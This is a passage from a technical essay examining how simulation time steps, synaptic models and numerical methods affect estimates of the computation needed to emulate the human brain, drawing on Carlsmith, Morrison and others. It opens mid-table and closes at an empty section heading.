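| Multiplication by the strength $w$ | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 12 | 2 |

If computing an exponential takes ten operations, processing one spike takes about 32. A synapse that receives one spike per second then needs about 32 operations per second, whatever the time step. A clock-driven program would need at least two multiplications per step to decay the two variables, or 2,000 per second with a 1 ms step and 20,000 with a 0.1 ms step.

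Carlsmith allowed "a few" operations per spike for short-term plasticity. The count above is higher, but a program can reduce it. If spikes fall only on clock ticks, it can look up the exponentials in a table. It can also calculate $x$ and $u$ once for all of a neuron's outgoing synapses that have the same $U$ and time constants, even if their strengths differ, because $x$ and $u$ then depend only on that neuron's spikes. Campagnola and colleagues found that the dynamics of excitatory synapses depend mainly on the type of neuron that receives the input, so each sending neuron might need only one pair of variables for each type of target. Such a model would leave out the considerable differences they found between synapses of the same type.

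Sharing would reduce memory use even more than it would reduce arithmetic. *Phenomenological modeling of diverse and heterogeneous synaptic dynamics at natural density* (Korcsak-Gorzo, Linssen and colleagues, 2023) puts the number of synapses in the human brain at roughly $5\times10^{14}$. Storing three four-byte numbers for each synapse would take 6 petabytes. With five types of target per neuron, the shared version would take about 5 terabytes. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the main hardware limits on simulating mammalian brains are now memory and the speed of communication between processors, rather than arithmetic.

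The time step can still slightly affect the result. According to its documentation, NEST Simulator's *tsodyks_synapse* ignores any part of a spike's time finer than the step when it updates the synapse's strength. In the example above, an error of 1 ms would change the release by about 1 per cent.

The model may introduce larger errors than the time step does. Campagnola and colleagues fitted a related model to more than a thousand synapses. It predicted their strength almost perfectly but reproduced only about half of the measured change between the first two spikes in a train of 50 spikes per second.

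### The cost of the synaptic response

The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar estimated in 2010 that calculating the receiving membrane's response to a release requires 40 operations per spike, assuming the response lasts 20 ms. He added one operation for multiplying by the synapse's strength and at least ten for learning. Carlsmith was unsure exactly how Sarpeshkar arrived at 40, but two operations per millisecond for 20 ms would give that figure. Two of the experts Carlsmith consulted thought a model could summarise the response fairly easily or leave it out.

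If the responses of many synapses rise and decay with the same time constants, their sum obeys the same equations as a single response. A neuron therefore needs only two variables for all its synapses of one kind, one for the rise and one for the decay. Each spike requires two additions, one to each variable. With a 1 ms step, the decay takes 2,000 multiplications per second. If 10,000 synapses each receive one spike per second, that is 0.2 multiplications per spike, for a total of 2.2 operations per spike instead of 40.

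The saving in computation is smaller if the model divides the dendrites into separate parts. With 100 parts, the decay takes 20 operations per spike with a 1 ms step and 200 with a 0.1 ms step. Unlike the update of $x$ and $u$, the decay takes a number of operations that depends on the time step, but this number grows with the number of dendritic parts rather than the number of synapses. NMDA receptors would need their own variables because their response lasts much longer.

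### When a firing rate can replace the spikes

If many similar synapses receive independent spikes at a rate $r(t)$, a modeller can replace them with one equation for their average store. Without facilitation, it is

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \frac{1-x}{\tau_{\text{rec}}} - U\,x\,r(t),$$

and each synapse releases $U x r$ per second on average. For Poisson spikes, this gives the exact average. With the values in the example, it predicts a release of 1.11 full stores per second at 20 spikes per second and 1.18 at 40, close to the results for regular spikes.

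It also shows how a large group of inputs responds to a sudden change. When the rate doubles from 20 to 40, the total release doubles immediately, because the stores have not yet had time to shrink. It then falls towards 1.18 with a time constant of

$$\frac{\tau_{\text{rec}}}{1+U r\,\tau_{\text{rec}}} = \frac{800\ \text{ms}}{17} \approx 47\ \text{ms}.$$

A step of a few milliseconds is short enough to follow this decline, although the rate itself may change faster.

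The rate version fails when the inputs are synchronous. If every input fires exactly once in a brief volley, each rested synapse releases 0.5 of its store. The rate equation gives an average release of $1-e^{-0.5} \approx 0.39$, because it applies to random spikes, where some synapses receive two and others none. The rate version also fails if the modeller averages the rate over too long a window, since five spikes in 40 ms and five spikes in 800 ms may then give the same rate. With facilitation, it is only approximate even for Poisson spikes. Recent spikes raise $u$ and lower $x$ at the same synapse, so multiplying their averages overestimates the release.

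### Facilitation as working memory

Mongillo, Barak and Tsodyks proposed in *Synaptic Theory of Working Memory* (2008) that facilitation can hold a memory for a second or more without continuous firing. When a group of connected neurons fires to represent an item, calcium builds up at the synapses between them. The neurons can then fall silent. While the synapses remain facilitated, a weak input to the whole network reactivates that group more easily than others, and the renewed firing restores the facilitation.

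The proposal requires facilitation that outlasts depression. The online chapter *動的シナプス* ("Dynamical synapses") gives this type of synapse a facilitation time constant of 1,500 ms and a recovery time constant of 200 ms. Suppose $U$ is 0.2 and the synapse receives ten spikes 20 ms apart. One second later, its store is almost full again but $u$ is still high, so the next spike releases 0.55 of the store instead of 0.20. If the next spike came three seconds after the burst instead, it would release 0.29.

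Tests of the theory have had mixed results. Wolff and colleagues (2017) asked people to remember the orientation of striped patterns and flashed an irrelevant image during the delay. The brain's electrical response to the flash revealed the remembered orientation when the ordinary recording seemed to contain no trace of it, as the theory predicts. But Barbosa, Lozano-Soldevilla and Compte (2021) reanalysed data from such experiments and found that the memory had been present in the brain's electrical activity all along, but the original analysis had too little statistical power to detect it.

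Better support comes from recordings in monkey prefrontal cortex (Barbosa and colleagues, 2020). Information about the previous trial disappeared from the neurons' firing between trials and reappeared shortly before the next stimulus. Something other than firing must have preserved the information, but it was not necessarily facilitation.

Another difficulty is that the theory requires facilitation between excitatory neurons. In Campagnola and colleagues' recordings, most synapses between these neurons depressed, and Testa-Silva and colleagues saw no facilitation in the pairs of human neurons they recorded. Neither group's human recordings settle the question for the prefrontal cortex, the area most often linked to working memory. Earlier experiments in ferrets did find facilitating synapses there.

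### Random release as a limit on precision

The equations above describe average release, but a real synapse releases each vesicle with some probability. The chance that a single release site responds to a spike ranges from less than 0.1 to more than 0.9, according to a textbook cited by Carlsmith. Many connections have several sites, which makes complete failure less likely. If each site has a 30 per cent chance of releasing a vesicle, a connection with one site fails 70 per cent of the time and one with six fails 12 per cent of the time. *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex* reports about six working sites per contact in one type of human synapse and 1.6 in the rat equivalent.

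Random release limits how precisely a neuron can fire, even if its input spikes arrive at the same times on every trial. Suppose 12 input spikes arrive each millisecond, each with a 50% chance of causing a release, and each release raises the voltage by 0.5 mV. Ignoring the leak, a neuron that needs another 15 mV to fire will reach threshold after about 5 ms. By then the number of releases has a standard deviation of 3.9 across trials, or 1.9 mV. Since the voltage rises by 3 mV per millisecond, the output spike has a jitter of about 0.65 ms. If the same inputs arrive at a quarter of the rate, the jitter is 2.6 ms.

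The delay before the response varies too. Boudkkazi and colleagues reported in 2007 that the delay between connected pairs of excitatory neurons varied by about 1 to 2 ms and was longer when release was less likely. Depression lengthened the delay and facilitation shortened it, so part of this variation can be predicted from the synapse's recent activity. A model with a fixed delay would not reproduce it, however small the time step. Fixed differences in delay between connections are easier to handle, because a program can give each synapse its own delay.

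A modeller can include random release without updating synapses more often. *Quantifying Repetitive Transmission at Chemical Synapses* describes a version of the Tsodyks-Markram model in which each site is either full or empty. An empty site refills within $\Delta$ with probability $1-e^{-\Delta/\tau_{\text{rec}}}$, so the program can wait until the next spike to decide whether it has refilled. Carlsmith expected random release to add little computation, but the neuroscientist Erik De Schutter told him it was an open question whether the brain controls this randomness in more complex ways.

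Rounding the output spikes in the example to the nearest millisecond would raise their jitter only from 0.65 to 0.71 ms. Random release is therefore another reason a 0.1 ms step would add little biological accuracy in most of the cortex.

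## What time step an accurate simulation needs

The biological evidence rarely justifies a time step much shorter than 1 ms in simulations of the cortex. Many simulations of cortical circuits still use 0.1 ms, and some detailed neuron models use 0.005 ms, usually because of the method of calculation.

### Euler's method and the exact update

Suppose a neuron's voltage decays towards rest with a time constant of 10 ms. After 10 ms, a fraction $e^{-1} \approx 0.368$ of the original difference from rest remains. Euler's method calculates how fast the voltage is falling at the start of each step and uses that rate for the whole step. The real decay slows during the step, so the method removes too much. With a 1 ms step, 90 per cent of the difference remains after each step, and $0.9^{10} \approx 0.349$ remains after ten. With a 0.1 ms step, $0.99^{100} \approx 0.366$ remains after a hundred.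 Using ten times as many steps reduces the error from about 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent.

The exact update multiplies the voltage by $e^{-\Delta t/\tau_m}$ instead, which for a 1 ms step is 0.905 rather than 0.9. Ten steps of 1 ms leave 0.368 of the starting voltage, as does a single step of 10 ms. The program calculates the factor once, before the simulation starts, so an exact update takes no more arithmetic than Euler's.

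In 1999, Rotter and Diesmann showed that the same approach works for a wide class of neuron models with several variables. Morrison, Straube and colleagues (2007), in *Exact Subthreshold Integration with Continuous Spike Times in Discrete-Time Neural Network Simulations*, explain the procedure. The program lists the neuron's voltage and synaptic currents in a vector $y$ and multiplies it at each step by a fixed matrix:

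$$y(t+\Delta t) = e^{A\Delta t}\,y(t),$$

where $A$ contains the coefficients of the model's equations. Lindqvist and Podobas (2024), in *Fast Algorithms for Spiking Neural Network Simulation with FPGAs*, give the numbers for a widely used model of a cortical circuit, in which the membrane time constant is 10 ms and synaptic currents decay over 0.5 ms. For a 0.1 ms step, the update is

$$I(t+\Delta t) = 0.82\,I(t), \qquad u(t+\Delta t) = 0.99\,u(t) + 0.00036\,I(t),$$

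with the synaptic current $I$ in picoamperes and the voltage $u$ in millivolts above rest. A longer step would change the three numbers but not the accuracy.

This works only if the equations are linear, so that doubling all the variables doubles their rates of change. The current through NMDA receptors is not linear, and neither are the currents that produce a real spike. The update is also exact only between spikes, and the program still has to determine when each spike occurs.

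### Stability and the sodium current

With a 1 ms step, Euler's method would fail for the synaptic current in that circuit. The method multiplies a decaying variable by $1-\Delta t/\tau$ at each step. Here that factor is $1 - 1/0.5 = -1$, so the current would alternate between positive and negative forever instead of fading. With a 1.2 ms step, the factor would be −1.4, and after ten steps the current would be 29 times its original size.

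A method is stable if such errors do not grow. Euler's method is stable for a decaying variable only if the step is shorter than twice the time constant. A stable step can still give inaccurate results. A 0.4 ms step is stable for this current but leaves 20 per cent of it after one step, instead of the correct 45 per cent.

The fastest process in a model limits the time step, even if the modeller cares only about the slow ones. Mathematicians call equations stiff when they combine very fast and very slow processes. The Hodgkin-Huxley model of 1952 is a well-known example. Its four variables are the voltage and three quantities that describe the state of the sodium and potassium channels. It calculates the spike from the opening and closing of these channels, whereas an integrate-and-fire model adds the spike by a rule.

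When a spike begins, sodium channels open within a fraction of a millisecond, and the membrane's conductance rises sharply. If the conductance reaches 30 millisiemens per square centimetre and the capacitance is 1 microfarad per square centimetre, the membrane time constant, $C/g$, falls to 0.033 ms. Euler's method is then stable only with steps shorter than about 0.067 ms.

*Simulation of Large Scale Neural Models With Event-Driven Connectivity Generation* reports a similar limit for a Hodgkin-Huxley model of a neuron from the striatum, a structure deep in the brain. It compares several time steps using a second-order Runge-Kutta method, which evaluates the slope twice per step to reduce the error. The spike was wrong with a 0.05 ms step and began to take the right shape at 0.03 ms. The paper's simulations used a 0.005 ms step.

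Such a short step is wasteful for most of the simulated time, because a neuron that fires once per second is spiking for only about a millisecond of each second. One remedy for instability is an implicit method, which uses the slope at the end of the step rather than the start. Each step then multiplies a decaying variable by $1/(1+\Delta t/\tau)$, which lies between 0 and 1 however long the step is. The result cannot grow without bound, but it can still be inaccurate. In the 10 ms decay example, ten implicit steps of 1 ms leave 0.386, which is about as far above the true value as Euler's result is below it.

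In *Design Fast Algorithms For Hodgkin-Huxley Neuronal Networks*, Tian and Zhou (2021) tested three ways to handle spikes: shortening the time step during a spike, solving part of the equations with exponentials, and using a library of results calculated in advance. In their model, neurons affect one another only through spikes, so between spikes a program can calculate each neuron separately, with its own method and step. All three methods allowed steps about ten times longer than ordinary Runge-Kutta methods did. The exponential method made the simulation up to 8 times faster, and the library up to 10 times. The networks kept the same average firing rate and the same largest Lyapunov exponent, which measures how fast small differences grow. So the steps of 0.1 ms or less that are common in Hodgkin-Huxley simulations are partly a result of using simple methods.

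### When spikes can occur only at clock ticks

Simple integrate-and-fire models leave out the sodium current, but a large time step can make them fire too slowly. Suppose a neuron receives a steady input and should fire every 10.25 ms, or 97.6 times per second. If spikes can occur only at 1 ms steps, the program detects the threshold crossing and resets the voltage at 11 ms, so the neuron fires only 90.9 times per second. With a 0.1 ms step, it fires 97.1 times per second.

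The loss occurs because the reset discards the charge that the neuron gathered between the true crossing and the next tick. *A Practical Guide to Tuning Spiking Neuronal Dynamics for Computational Neuroscience* (2025) describes a correction that takes little computation, for a neuron that has no leak and charges at a constant rate. The program subtracts the threshold from the voltage instead of resetting it to a fixed value, so the excess counts towards the next spike. Individual spikes still come late, but the error in the firing rate approaches zero as the run gets longer.

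A simulation with correct firing rates can still have the wrong synchrony. In *On Numerical Simulations of Integrate-and-Fire Neural Networks*, Hansel, Mato and colleagues (1998) found that both Euler's method and a second-order Runge-Kutta method needed very small steps to reproduce the synchrony of large networks. If two neurons reach threshold 0.3 ms apart but within the same step, the simulation assigns both spikes the same time. The spikes then reach other neurons together, which can make more neurons fire simultaneously.

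A more accurate method of calculating the voltage does not remove the error caused by rounding each spike to the next tick. With a second-order method, a step ten times shorter reduces the error in a smoothly changing voltage about a hundredfold. The rounding error, which can be up to one full step, falls only tenfold, so it soon becomes the main source of error as the step gets shorter.

Hansel and colleagues, and independently Shelley and Tao in *Efficient and Accurate Time-Stepping Schemes for Integrate-and-Fire Neuronal Networks* (2001), dealt with the problem by estimating when the voltage crossed the threshold within the step. Suppose the threshold is 20 mV above rest, and the voltage rises from 19.6 to 20.6 mV above rest during a 1 ms step. A straight line between the two values reaches the threshold after 0.4 ms. The program records the spike at that time and corrects the voltage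 for the remaining 0.6 ms.

Morrison and colleagues repeated the experiment with a network of 128 neurons that all excited one another. They measured synchrony as

$$S = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_t\big[\langle V_i\rangle_i\big]}{\big\langle \mathrm{Var}_t[V_i]\big\rangle_i},$$

the variance over time of the network's average voltage, divided by the average variance of the single neurons' voltages. In a large network, $S$ is 1 if all the voltages move together and close to 0 if they fluctuate independently, because independent fluctuations cancel in the average. A simulation with spikes on a 0.031 ms grid had considerable errors in synchrony. One that interpolated the spike times was accurate with a step of 0.25 ms, eight times longer.

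Simulating synchrony to within about 1 per cent required errors in a single neuron's spike times to be no larger than about 0.01 ms. This does not imply that the neurons communicate with that precision. In this artificial network, every neuron had the same properties and received the same steady current, so small timing errors could accumulate. The errors in synchrony also disappeared as the network approached independent firing, which is closer to the usual state of the cortex.

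### Exact spike times with a coarse clock

A clock-driven program can keep exact spike times if every spike takes at least one step to reach its target. Morrison and colleagues did this by recording two numbers for each spike, the step in which it occurred and its offset within that step.

They tested two versions. In the first, a neuron processes its input spikes in order, updating its state and checking the threshold at each one. Their test neuron received 16,000 input spikes per second, so it checked the threshold about every 0.06 ms, even if the clock step was much longer.

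The second version avoids sorting the spikes. If a spike arrives 0.3 ms before the end of a step, the program immediately calculates its effect at the end of the step and adds this to a running total. The effects add up to the same total in any order because the equations are linear. The program then needs only one update per neuron per step, plus a small calculation for each input spike, but it checks whether the neuron has reached threshold only at the end of the step.

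Making the time step ten times shorter reduces the error in spike times tenfold without interpolation, a hundredfold with linear interpolation, and ten-thousandfold with cubic interpolation. The program must also keep the exact times of both input and output spikes. Processing inputs exactly gave no real advantage if the program then rounded the output spike times, and rounding the input times left the voltage too inaccurate for good interpolation.

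Using exact spike times requires extra computation for every input, so rounding spikes to the clock is always faster at the same time step. Morrison and colleagues argued that a fair comparison should hold the error constant. They measured running times in a network of 12,800 neurons and 15.6 million synapses, and errors in a single neuron with similar input. Rounding was faster if spike-time errors of more than 0.023 ms were acceptable. For smaller errors, the second exact-time version was faster because it could use a longer step. The more input spikes a neuron receives, the smaller the error must be before exact times are faster.

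Biological spike times in most cortical circuits vary by a millisecond or more, so simulating them doesn't require an error as small as 0.023 ms. The simple method will often take less computation. Exact spike times are useful for networks prone to artificial synchrony and for checking whether the time step caused an observed effect.

A simulation with a long time step is more likely to miss a brief threshold crossing, even if it computes spike times exactly. *Perfect Detection of Spikes in the Linear Sub-threshold Dynamics of Point Neurons* presents a test that finds every such crossing in models with linear equations.

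### Operations per neuron

In 2004, Eugene Izhikevich published the best-known comparison of how much computation it takes to simulate different neuron models. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* extends this comparison, counting an addition or multiplication as one operation, a division as four and an exponential as ten. All the models use Euler's method.

| Neuron model | Variables | Operations per step | Step | Operations per simulated second |
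|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | 1 | 5 | 1 ms | 5,000 |
| Izhikevich | 2 | 13 | 1 ms | 13,000 |
| Adaptive exponential | 2 | 28 | 0.1 ms | 280,000 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | 4 | 120 | 0.1 ms | 1,200,000 |

At each time step, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron needs three operations to calculate the slope and two to apply it. The Hodgkin-Huxley neuron needs 60 operations for exponentials alone, because six of its functions contain one. These counts cover only the neuron with a minimal input current. Adding one decaying conductance for excitation and one for inhibition takes about eight more operations per step, which more than doubles the total for the simplest model but hardly changes it for the most detailed one.

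The Hodgkin-Huxley neuron takes 24 times as much computation per step as the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It takes 240 times as much per simulated second, because its time step in the table is also ten times shorter. If both models used a step of 0.1 ms, the ratio per simulated second would be 24. Bossard, Bekri and Destexhe state that they chose the steps in their table to reproduce Izhikevich's comparison, and that these steps do not give the models equal accuracy.

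The 1 ms step is especially doubtful for the Izhikevich model. Its voltage accelerates upwards during a spike and would reach infinity in a finite time if the program did not stop it at a chosen cutoff. In *On the simulation of nonlinear bidimensional spiking neuron models*, Touboul (2010) proved that the errors of fixed-step methods in such models grow without limit as the cutoff rises. The errors affect the time of the spike and a second variable, which represents the neuron's adaptation to its recent firing. The value of this variable at the spike helps determine when the neuron fires next, so an error can change the rest of the firing pattern. Touboul therefore proposed a method that varies the time step.

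Comparing neuron models at equal accuracy has changed their ranking by the computation they need. Skocik and Long (2014) determined how short a time step each model needed for an accurate solution under several numerical methods. The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron still needed the least computation, but the Hodgkin-Huxley and Izhikevich models needed about the same amount as each other. Valadez-Godínez and colleagues (2020) found that the Izhikevich model needed the most computation of those they tested. Both studies used neurons in a regular firing mode, so the ranking may differ for other kinds of activity.

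In these comparisons, accuracy means how closely a simulation matches the exact solution of the model's own equations. An integrate-and-fire model solved exactly may still behave less like a real neuron than a Hodgkin-Huxley model solved approximately. The number of operations per second depends on the biological detail in the model, the numerical method and the acceptable error. The figure of 1.2 million for a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron applies only to a particular method and acceptable error, so quoting it without them is misleading.

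### Steps used in large simulations

In 2014, Potjans and Diesmann published a model of the tissue under one square millimetre of cortex, which has become a standard test for simulators. It contains 77,169 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and about 300 million synapses, and simulators usually run it with a step of 0.1 ms. The exact update computes the model's membrane and synaptic currents accurately at any step, so these currents do not explain the choice of 0.1 ms.

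The transmission delays explain it better. Lindqvist and Podobas give the inhibitory delays an average of 0.75 ms and a standard deviation of 0.325 ms. If the delays are normally distributed, roughly three-quarters of them are shorter than 1 ms. A simulation with a 1 ms step would have to lengthen all of these, so inhibition would often arrive too late. This could alter the network's behaviour even if its neurons never used sub-millisecond timing to carry information.

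The shorter step can also limit how fast a machine runs. SpiNNaker, a computer built for simulating spiking neurons, was designed to run in real time with a 1 ms step. *Performance Comparison of the Digital Neuromorphic Hardware SpiNNaker* reports that the cortical circuit's 0.1 ms step made it at least ten times slower than real time, and that it had to run twenty times slower than real time to avoid losing spikes. The short step is less of an obstacle on newer hardware. Lindqvist and Podobas ran the circuit about 25 per cent faster than real time on a single reconfigurable chip.

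To test how much accuracy the circuit needs, the SpiNNaker comparison also included two simulations in the simulator NEST, one with spikes on the 0.1 ms grid and one with exact spike times. Their activity had closely similar statistics. The network fires irregularly, so it does not share the extreme sensitivity of Hansel and colleagues' network. These results show that a step below 0.1 ms would improve accuracy little here, but they don't show how much longer the step could be.

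Some task-performing models use longer steps. Chris Eliasmith's Spaun, a network of 2.5 million simple neurons that can recognise, remember and copy digits, uses steps of 1 ms. A modeller who builds a network for a task can choose neurons and synapses that work at this step, whereas a model of the cortical circuit has to reproduce measured delays. Spaun therefore shows that spiking networks can perform such tasks with 1 ms steps, but not that a faithful copy of the cortex could use them.

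### What accuracy means in a chaotic network

A single neuron usually recovers from numerical errors. Brette and colleagues gave an integrate-and-fire neuron the same random input with steps of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 ms, and compared the results with an exact event-driven simulation. Voltage differences soon appeared, then faded with the membrane time constant. *EvtSNN* reports the same recovery. In its tests, however, a 1 ms step changed the firing pattern, while a 0.01 ms step came close to the exact result. Under strong input, voltage differences could build up before they faded, and the neuron gained, lost or delayed spikes.

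Numerical errors in spike timing, like biological jitter, are largest when the voltage crosses the threshold slowly, so a simulation is least accurate for the spikes whose timing also varies most in a real neuron.

In a chaotic network, errors spread from neuron to neuron instead of fading. Morrison and colleagues point out that adding the same numbers in a different order changes how the computer rounds the last digits, which soon leads to entirely different spikes. They call a very small step pointless for such networks if a longer one preserves the large-scale measures of interest.

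*Numerical analysis for leaky-integrate-fire networks under Euler-Maruyama* (Dou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction mathematically precise. The strong error measures how far a simulated trial departs from the exact solution with the same random input. The weak error measures how far averages, such as firing rates, depart from their exact values. The paper analyses Euler's method with added noise in feedforward networks.

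Under certain assumptions, the weak error (the error in averages) is proportional to the step. The mean square of the strong error (the error in individual trials) is roughly proportional to the step, so the typical error shrinks only with the step's square root. A tenfold gain in accuracy therefore requires a step ten times shorter for averages and about a hundred times shorter for individual trials. The strong result covers only trials in which the exact and simulated neurons fire the same number of spikes, and networks with feedback require further assumptions.

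Morrison and colleagues suggest that modellers interested in large-scale activity resolve spike times about ten times more finely than the timescale of the phenomenon. By this rule, a response that unfolds over 10 ms needs a resolution of 1 ms, and one that unfolds over 2 ms needs 0.2 ms. The 0.2 ms resolution is finer than the 1 ms step that the encoding timescales in the touch area seem to allow. However, the rule applies to the resolution of spike times, so a program can meet it with a longer time step if it stores each spike's offset within the step.

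Learning can make even averages depend on small timing errors. Under spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a synapse becomes stronger if its input arrives shortly before the neuron fires and weaker if it arrives shortly after. Suppose three inputs arrive within one time step, and the first two are enough to make the neuron fire. The third arrives after the neuron fires, so its synapse should become weaker, but a program that moves all three inputs to the end of the step strengthens it instead.

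Brette and colleagues simulated one neuron with 1,000 such synapses and found that the precision of the simulation changed the neuron's average firing rate and the distribution of its synaptic strengths. Some synapses grew stronger at one precision and weaker at another. A modeller therefore cannot assume that timing errors will average out in a network that learns this way. Exact spike times may be worth the extra computation even if the trained network would tolerate a coarse time step.

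## How the time step changes estimates of the brain's FLOP/s

In the formula of Brette and colleagues, simulating $N$ neurons for one second costs

$$c_U\,\frac{N}{\Delta t} + c_P\,F N p,$$

where $c_U$ is the number of operations per neuron update, $c_P$ the number per delivered spike, $F$ the firing rate and $p$ the number of synapses per neuron. Because only the first term depends on the time step, a step ten times shorter can raise the total almost tenfold or hardly at all.

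### When a shorter step raises the total

Suppose that each update takes 13 FLOPs, the usual count for Izhikevich's neuron model, and each delivery takes one addition. With 10,000 synapses and one spike per second at each, a neuron needs 10,000 FLOP/s for deliveries and $13/\Delta t$ for updates. The two costs are equal when

$$\Delta t = \frac{13}{10{,}000}\ \text{s} = 1.3\ \text{ms}.$$

The table scales these costs up to $10^{11}$ neurons, the round number that Carlsmith uses for the human brain.

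| Time step | Updates, FLOP/s per neuron | Deliveries, FLOP/s per neuron | Whole brain, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 1,300 | 10,000 | $1.1\times10^{15}$ |
| 1.3 ms | 10,000 | 10,000 | $2.0\times10^{15}$ |
| 1 ms | 13,000 | 10,000 | $2.3\times10^{15}$ |
| 0.1 ms | 130,000 | 10,000 | $1.4\times10^{16}$ |
| 0.01 ms | 1,300,000 | 10,000 | $1.3\times10^{17}$ |

Shortening the step from 10 ms to 1 ms only doubles the total, because deliveries make up most of it at 10 ms. Shortening the step again to 0.1 ms multiplies the total by six.

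Updating neurons and delivering their spikes take the same number of FLOPs at a step of $c_U/(c_P F p)$. This crossover comes at a longer step if neurons fire less often. Peter Lennie estimated in 2003, from the energy that spikes consume, that cortical neurons fire only 0.16 times per second on average. At that rate, the crossover would be at about 8 ms, and the choice between 1 ms and 0.1 ms would matter even more. The choice matters less if synapses perform a lot of computation. If each delivery took 100 FLOPs instead of one, shortening the step from 1 ms to 0.1 ms would raise the total by only 12 per cent.

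Computing exact spike times can take as many FLOP/s as using a short time step. Updating a neuron at each of its 10,000 inputs per second takes 130,000 FLOP/s, the same as updating it every 0.1 ms, although Morrison and colleagues' method avoids most of this computation. Simulating transmission delays adds little computation, because the program stores and retrieves each spike once, however short the time step.

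The formula leaves out electrical synapses, where current flows directly between two neurons even when neither fires. Chris Eliasmith told Carlsmith that a program can model such a synapse by updating it at every time step. With a 1 ms step, each electrical synapse would need 1,000 updates per second, while an ordinary synapse that receives one spike per second would need one. If one synapse in a thousand were electrical, the electrical synapses would therefore need about as many updates as all the others combined. With a 0.1 ms step, the same would be true if one in ten thousand were electrical. Carlsmith doubts that electrical synapses would raise the total much, mainly because neuroscientists treat their role as minor. That is weak evidence, since even synapses with a minor role could need frequent updates.

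### Counting synapses by the spike or by the step

Carlsmith multiplies the brain's $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ synapses by an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, which gives $10^{13}$ to $10^{15}$ synaptic events per second. Many earlier estimates assumed much higher firing rates. He prefers low rates largely because Lennie calculated that an average of 1.8 spikes per second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.

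If each spike arriving at a synapse takes one FLOP to process, the synapses need $10^{13}$ to $10^{15}$ FLOP/s. If a program instead updates every synapse every millisecond, it performs $10^{17}$ to $10^{18}$ updates per second, and a 0.1 ms step raises this to $10^{18}$ to $10^{19}$. Carlsmith assumes that a program can skip updates when no spike arrives, as it can for short-term plasticity, and acknowledges that his estimate depends heavily on this assumption.

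The assumption also changes how much computation dendrites appear to add. One of his examples compares a neuron that simply adds up 1,000 inputs with one that first adds them in ten groups of 100 and applies a nonlinear function to each group. At one FLOP per addition and ten per nonlinear function, the simple neuron takes 1,010 FLOPs per step and the grouped one takes 1,120, or 11 per cent more. This count includes all 1,000 inputs at every step. If each input receives one spike per second and the step is 1 ms, about one input is active per step. A program that adds only active inputs would need about 11 FLOPs per step for the simple neuron and 121 for the grouped one. The groups still add 110 FLOPs per step, but the total is now eleven times that of the simple neuron.

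The time step also affects estimates of the compute needed for learning. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOPs per synaptic event for learning, and many of the experts he consulted found 1 to 100 reasonable. Simple rules that strengthen or weaken a synapse according to the activity of the two neurons it connects take perhaps 3 to 5 FLOPs per update. If a program had to recalculate chemical processes in each synapse every millisecond, even one FLOP per update would require $10^{17}$ to $10^{18}$ FLOP/s. Some learning processes take seconds or minutes, which suggests that they need fewer updates, but even a slow change can depend on precise timing, as in spike-timing-dependent plasticity.

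### Separating the time step from the neuron model

Carlsmith also estimates how much computation it takes to determine when neurons fire. The simplest model he compares is a ReLU, a unit common in artificial neural networks that outputs positive input unchanged and turns negative input into zero.

| Neuron model | FLOPs per step | Time step | FLOP/s for $10^{11}$ neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 | 10 ms | $10^{13}$ |
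| Izhikevich | 13 | 1 ms | $10^{15}$ |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | 120 | 0.1 ms | $10^{17}$ |
| Beniaguev and colleagues' network | $10^7$ | 1 ms | $10^{21}$ |

The estimates rise a hundredfold as the step shrinks from 10 ms to 1 ms, and another hundredfold from 1 ms to 0.1 ms. Finer timing explains only part of this increase, because the models also become more complicated. Before rounding, the Hodgkin-Huxley estimate is 12,000 times the ReLU estimate, with a factor of 100 from the shorter step and a factor of 120 from the extra arithmetic per step.

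Simple numerical methods are part of the reason the Hodgkin-Huxley model uses such a short time step, so even the factor of 100 is only partly due to biological precision.

The network that Beniaguev and colleagues trained to imitate a detailed neuron uses the same 1 ms step as the Izhikevich model, so the estimate based on it is about a million times higher entirely because each step takes more arithmetic. With Spieler and colleagues' smaller model, which takes roughly 8,000 multiply-adds per millisecond, the estimate would be $1.6\times10^7$ FLOP/s per neuron, or $1.6\times10^{18}$ FLOP/s for $10^{11}$ neurons. Only about 16 billion of the brain's neurons are in the cortex, and most of the others are small cells in the cerebellum with few synapses. If only cortical neurons needed such a model, simulating them would take about $2.6\times10^{17}$ FLOP/s.

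### Calculating a neuron's output less often

All these figures are based on the assumption that a program calculates at every step whether each neuron fires. Paul Christiano, who advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions, suggested to Carlsmith that the program could instead collect the inputs over several steps, then calculate the output spikes for all of those steps at once.

A program could also use 0.1 ms steps only when a neuron comes close to threshold, as it could for dendrites. If each update took 13 FLOPs, and the program updated the neuron every millisecond and recalculated 5 per cent of those milliseconds in 0.1 ms steps, it would need 19,500 FLOP/s per neuron. A constant 0.1 ms step would need 130,000 FLOP/s.

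The delays between neurons limit how long a stretch the program can calculate at once. Neighbouring cortical neurons affect each other after about a millisecond. If the program calculated 10 ms of one neuron's output at once, it would have to ignore or guess the signals that other neurons send back during that time. Longer stretches are therefore safer for neurons whose inputs come from far away.

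Rahul Sarpeshkar's 2010 estimate counts the computation for firing even less often. It appears to allow 1,200 FLOPs per output spike, which is what a Hodgkin-Huxley model needs to simulate one millisecond, and none for the time between spikes. At Sarpeshkar's assumed 5 spikes per second, this gives 6,000 FLOP/s per neuron and $6\times10^{14}$ FLOP/s for the whole brain. Running the model continuously would take 1.2 million FLOP/s per neuron.

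A program must track a neuron's voltage between spikes, because that voltage determines when the next spike occurs. Sarpeshkar's figure is plausible only if a calculation that takes fewer FLOPs tracks the voltage until the neuron is about to fire. His 40 FLOPs for the response to each input spike may cover part of this work. He allows at least 50 FLOPs per synaptic event and assumes 240 trillion synapses, which gives $6\times10^{16}$ FLOP/s. Firing accounts for only about 1 per cent of this estimate, so even a tenfold error in that part would barely change the total.

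### Why Carlsmith chose $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$

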